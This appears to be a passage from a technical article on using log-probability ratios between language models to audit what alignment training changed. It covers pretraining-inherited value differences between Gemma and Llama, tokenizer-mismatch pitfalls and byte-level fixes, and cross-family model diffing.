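They repeated the comparison for every pairing of a Gemma 2 chat model with a Llama 3 chat model of up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the difference mostly grew with model size. "Love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens, and "Freedom" ranked among the highest in 17 pairs. The pattern is consistent, but the pairs reuse the same few models and all use one question, so they are far from 21 independent tests.

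### Inherited values or a mixture of everything

Christian and colleagues conclude that the Llama and Gemma families have different values, which they acquired in pretraining. There is good evidence that the difference began that early. The researchers compared how highly each model ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "family". Llama favoured the achievement words and Gemma the relationship words, in the pretrained models as well as the chat models. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing in the world, as expected if the rankings reflect approval and not just how familiar the words are.

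They also trained new reward models from a Gemma and a Llama chat model, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Roughly 100,000 pairs or more largely overcame it, but did not close the gap between either family and a third, Qwen.

This evidence also shows why the log-ratio between two families can't isolate alignment training. An auditor who took Gemma for the reference model and Llama for the aligned one would conclude that Llama's developers had rewarded "Freedom" over "Love". They need not have done so, since the preference was already there in pretraining. Splitting the log-ratio of the two chat models makes the problem clear:

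$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama chat}}}{\pi_{\text{Gemma chat}}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama chat}}}{\pi_{\text{Llama base}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama base}}}{\pi_{\text{Gemma base}}}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{Gemma chat}}}{\pi_{\text{Gemma base}}}.$$

Only the first term describes what Llama's developers did after pretraining. The last term describes what Gemma's developers did, but with the sign reversed. If both companies had taught their models to say "Love" equally strongly, the two effects would cancel and the combined ratio would reflect neither.

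The paper reports the weighted scores only for pairs of chat models. The researchers also had the pretrained versions, so they could have calculated the three terms separately and shown how much each contributed to "Freedom". Without that breakdown, the 21 comparisons are evidence that the families differ, but the evidence that pretraining is the cause comes from the other experiments.

### When the tokenizers don't match

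Some high-scoring tokens in the published comparison are word fragments, such as "Cur" and "Wis". They may score high because the two models split text into tokens differently. Suppose both models answer "Wisdom" 1 percent of the time, but Gemma has a token for the whole word while Llama writes "Wis" and then "dom". "Wis" would have a probability of 0.01 under Llama and perhaps one in a million under Gemma, for a weighted score of 0.046. Its score in the paper is 0.027, so two models that give the same answer equally often could produce a difference that large. "Wisdom" would not appear in the list, because Christian and colleagues could score only tokens that both vocabularies contain. They warn that comparisons across tokenizers require care.

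The log-ratio still has a meaning for a complete response, even when the two models split the text into different tokens. An auditor subtracts the reference model's total log-probability from the aligned model's. Both totals are slightly too low, because the same text can be split into tokens in many ways and software normally scores only the standard one. *Broken Tokens* (2025) notes that many researchers define a text's probability as the sum of the probabilities of all its possible token sequences.

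Token-level log-ratios are harder to correct when the two models use different tokenizers. Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, give the example of the text "111+11=12". Llama 3 will never write "2" as the next token after this text, because its tokenizer has a single token for "122" and would have used that instead. A model that reads one character at a time should give "2" a high probability. The log-ratio between the two models for this token would be enormous, even if both could do the sum correctly.

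*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that such models need a common space before their predictions can be combined or compared. Bytes, the units in which computers store text, can provide one. The method in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds every valid token sequence that covers the text so far, groups these sequences by the byte that comes next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. On English text, the converted model predicted about as well as the original (0.87 versus 0.85 bits per character). Older exact methods could be very slow. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that one took several hours on 40 examples that normally take a few minutes.

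Phan and colleagues instead calculate the probabilities that one model assigns to another model's tokens. Their method is exact and fast if one vocabulary is a subset of the other. For other pairs of vocabularies, they offer a slow exact method and a faster approximation.

### The tokenizer's own contribution

Even a shared unit doesn't make the comparison neutral. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) consider untrained models that give every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a text of $N$ tokens has a log-probability of $-N\log V$, which depends on the tokenizer. Two tokenizers with the same vocabulary size but built by different methods differed by 0.88 bits per byte on English text. Over a 100-byte refusal, that difference gives a log-ratio of 61 nats between two untrained models.

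Training should remove much of this difference, but some remains. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the log-probability of a correct multiple-choice answer into parts, including one for giving any of the listed answers and one for choosing the correct answer among them. In 49 trained models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first of these.

The first part is the same for every listed answer to a question, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's log-ratio from another's. The reward gap is therefore safer than a raw log-ratio when the tokenizers don't match. However, this result comes from exam questions, and a short refusal and a long harmful answer may be much less alike than four exam options.

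### Comparisons beyond the log-ratio

Researchers can also compare two models' internal activations instead of their token probabilities. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) train a separate network to describe both models' activations with one set of features, some reserved for each model. They found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and one for refusing on copyright grounds in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Kocher and colleagues suggest that part of this technique could help extend Diff Mining to models with different tokenizers. But features that distinguish two model families can also come from pretraining, so this approach doesn't isolate alignment either.

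A log-ratio between a chat model and its own base model can also improve a model from another family. Hayase and colleagues computed the byte-level log-ratio of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model to its base model, then added it to the log-probabilities of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The combination solved 76.6 percent of a set of school maths problems, compared with 55.3 percent for Llama alone and 51.9 percent for the OLMo chat model.

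An auditor could not measure how alignment changed a model with an unpublished base by using the same arithmetic to estimate the missing reference. The auditor would make the estimate by subtracting the OLMo difference from the aligned model's predictions, so the log-ratio of the aligned model to the estimate would be the OLMo difference again, whatever the aligned model's developers had done.
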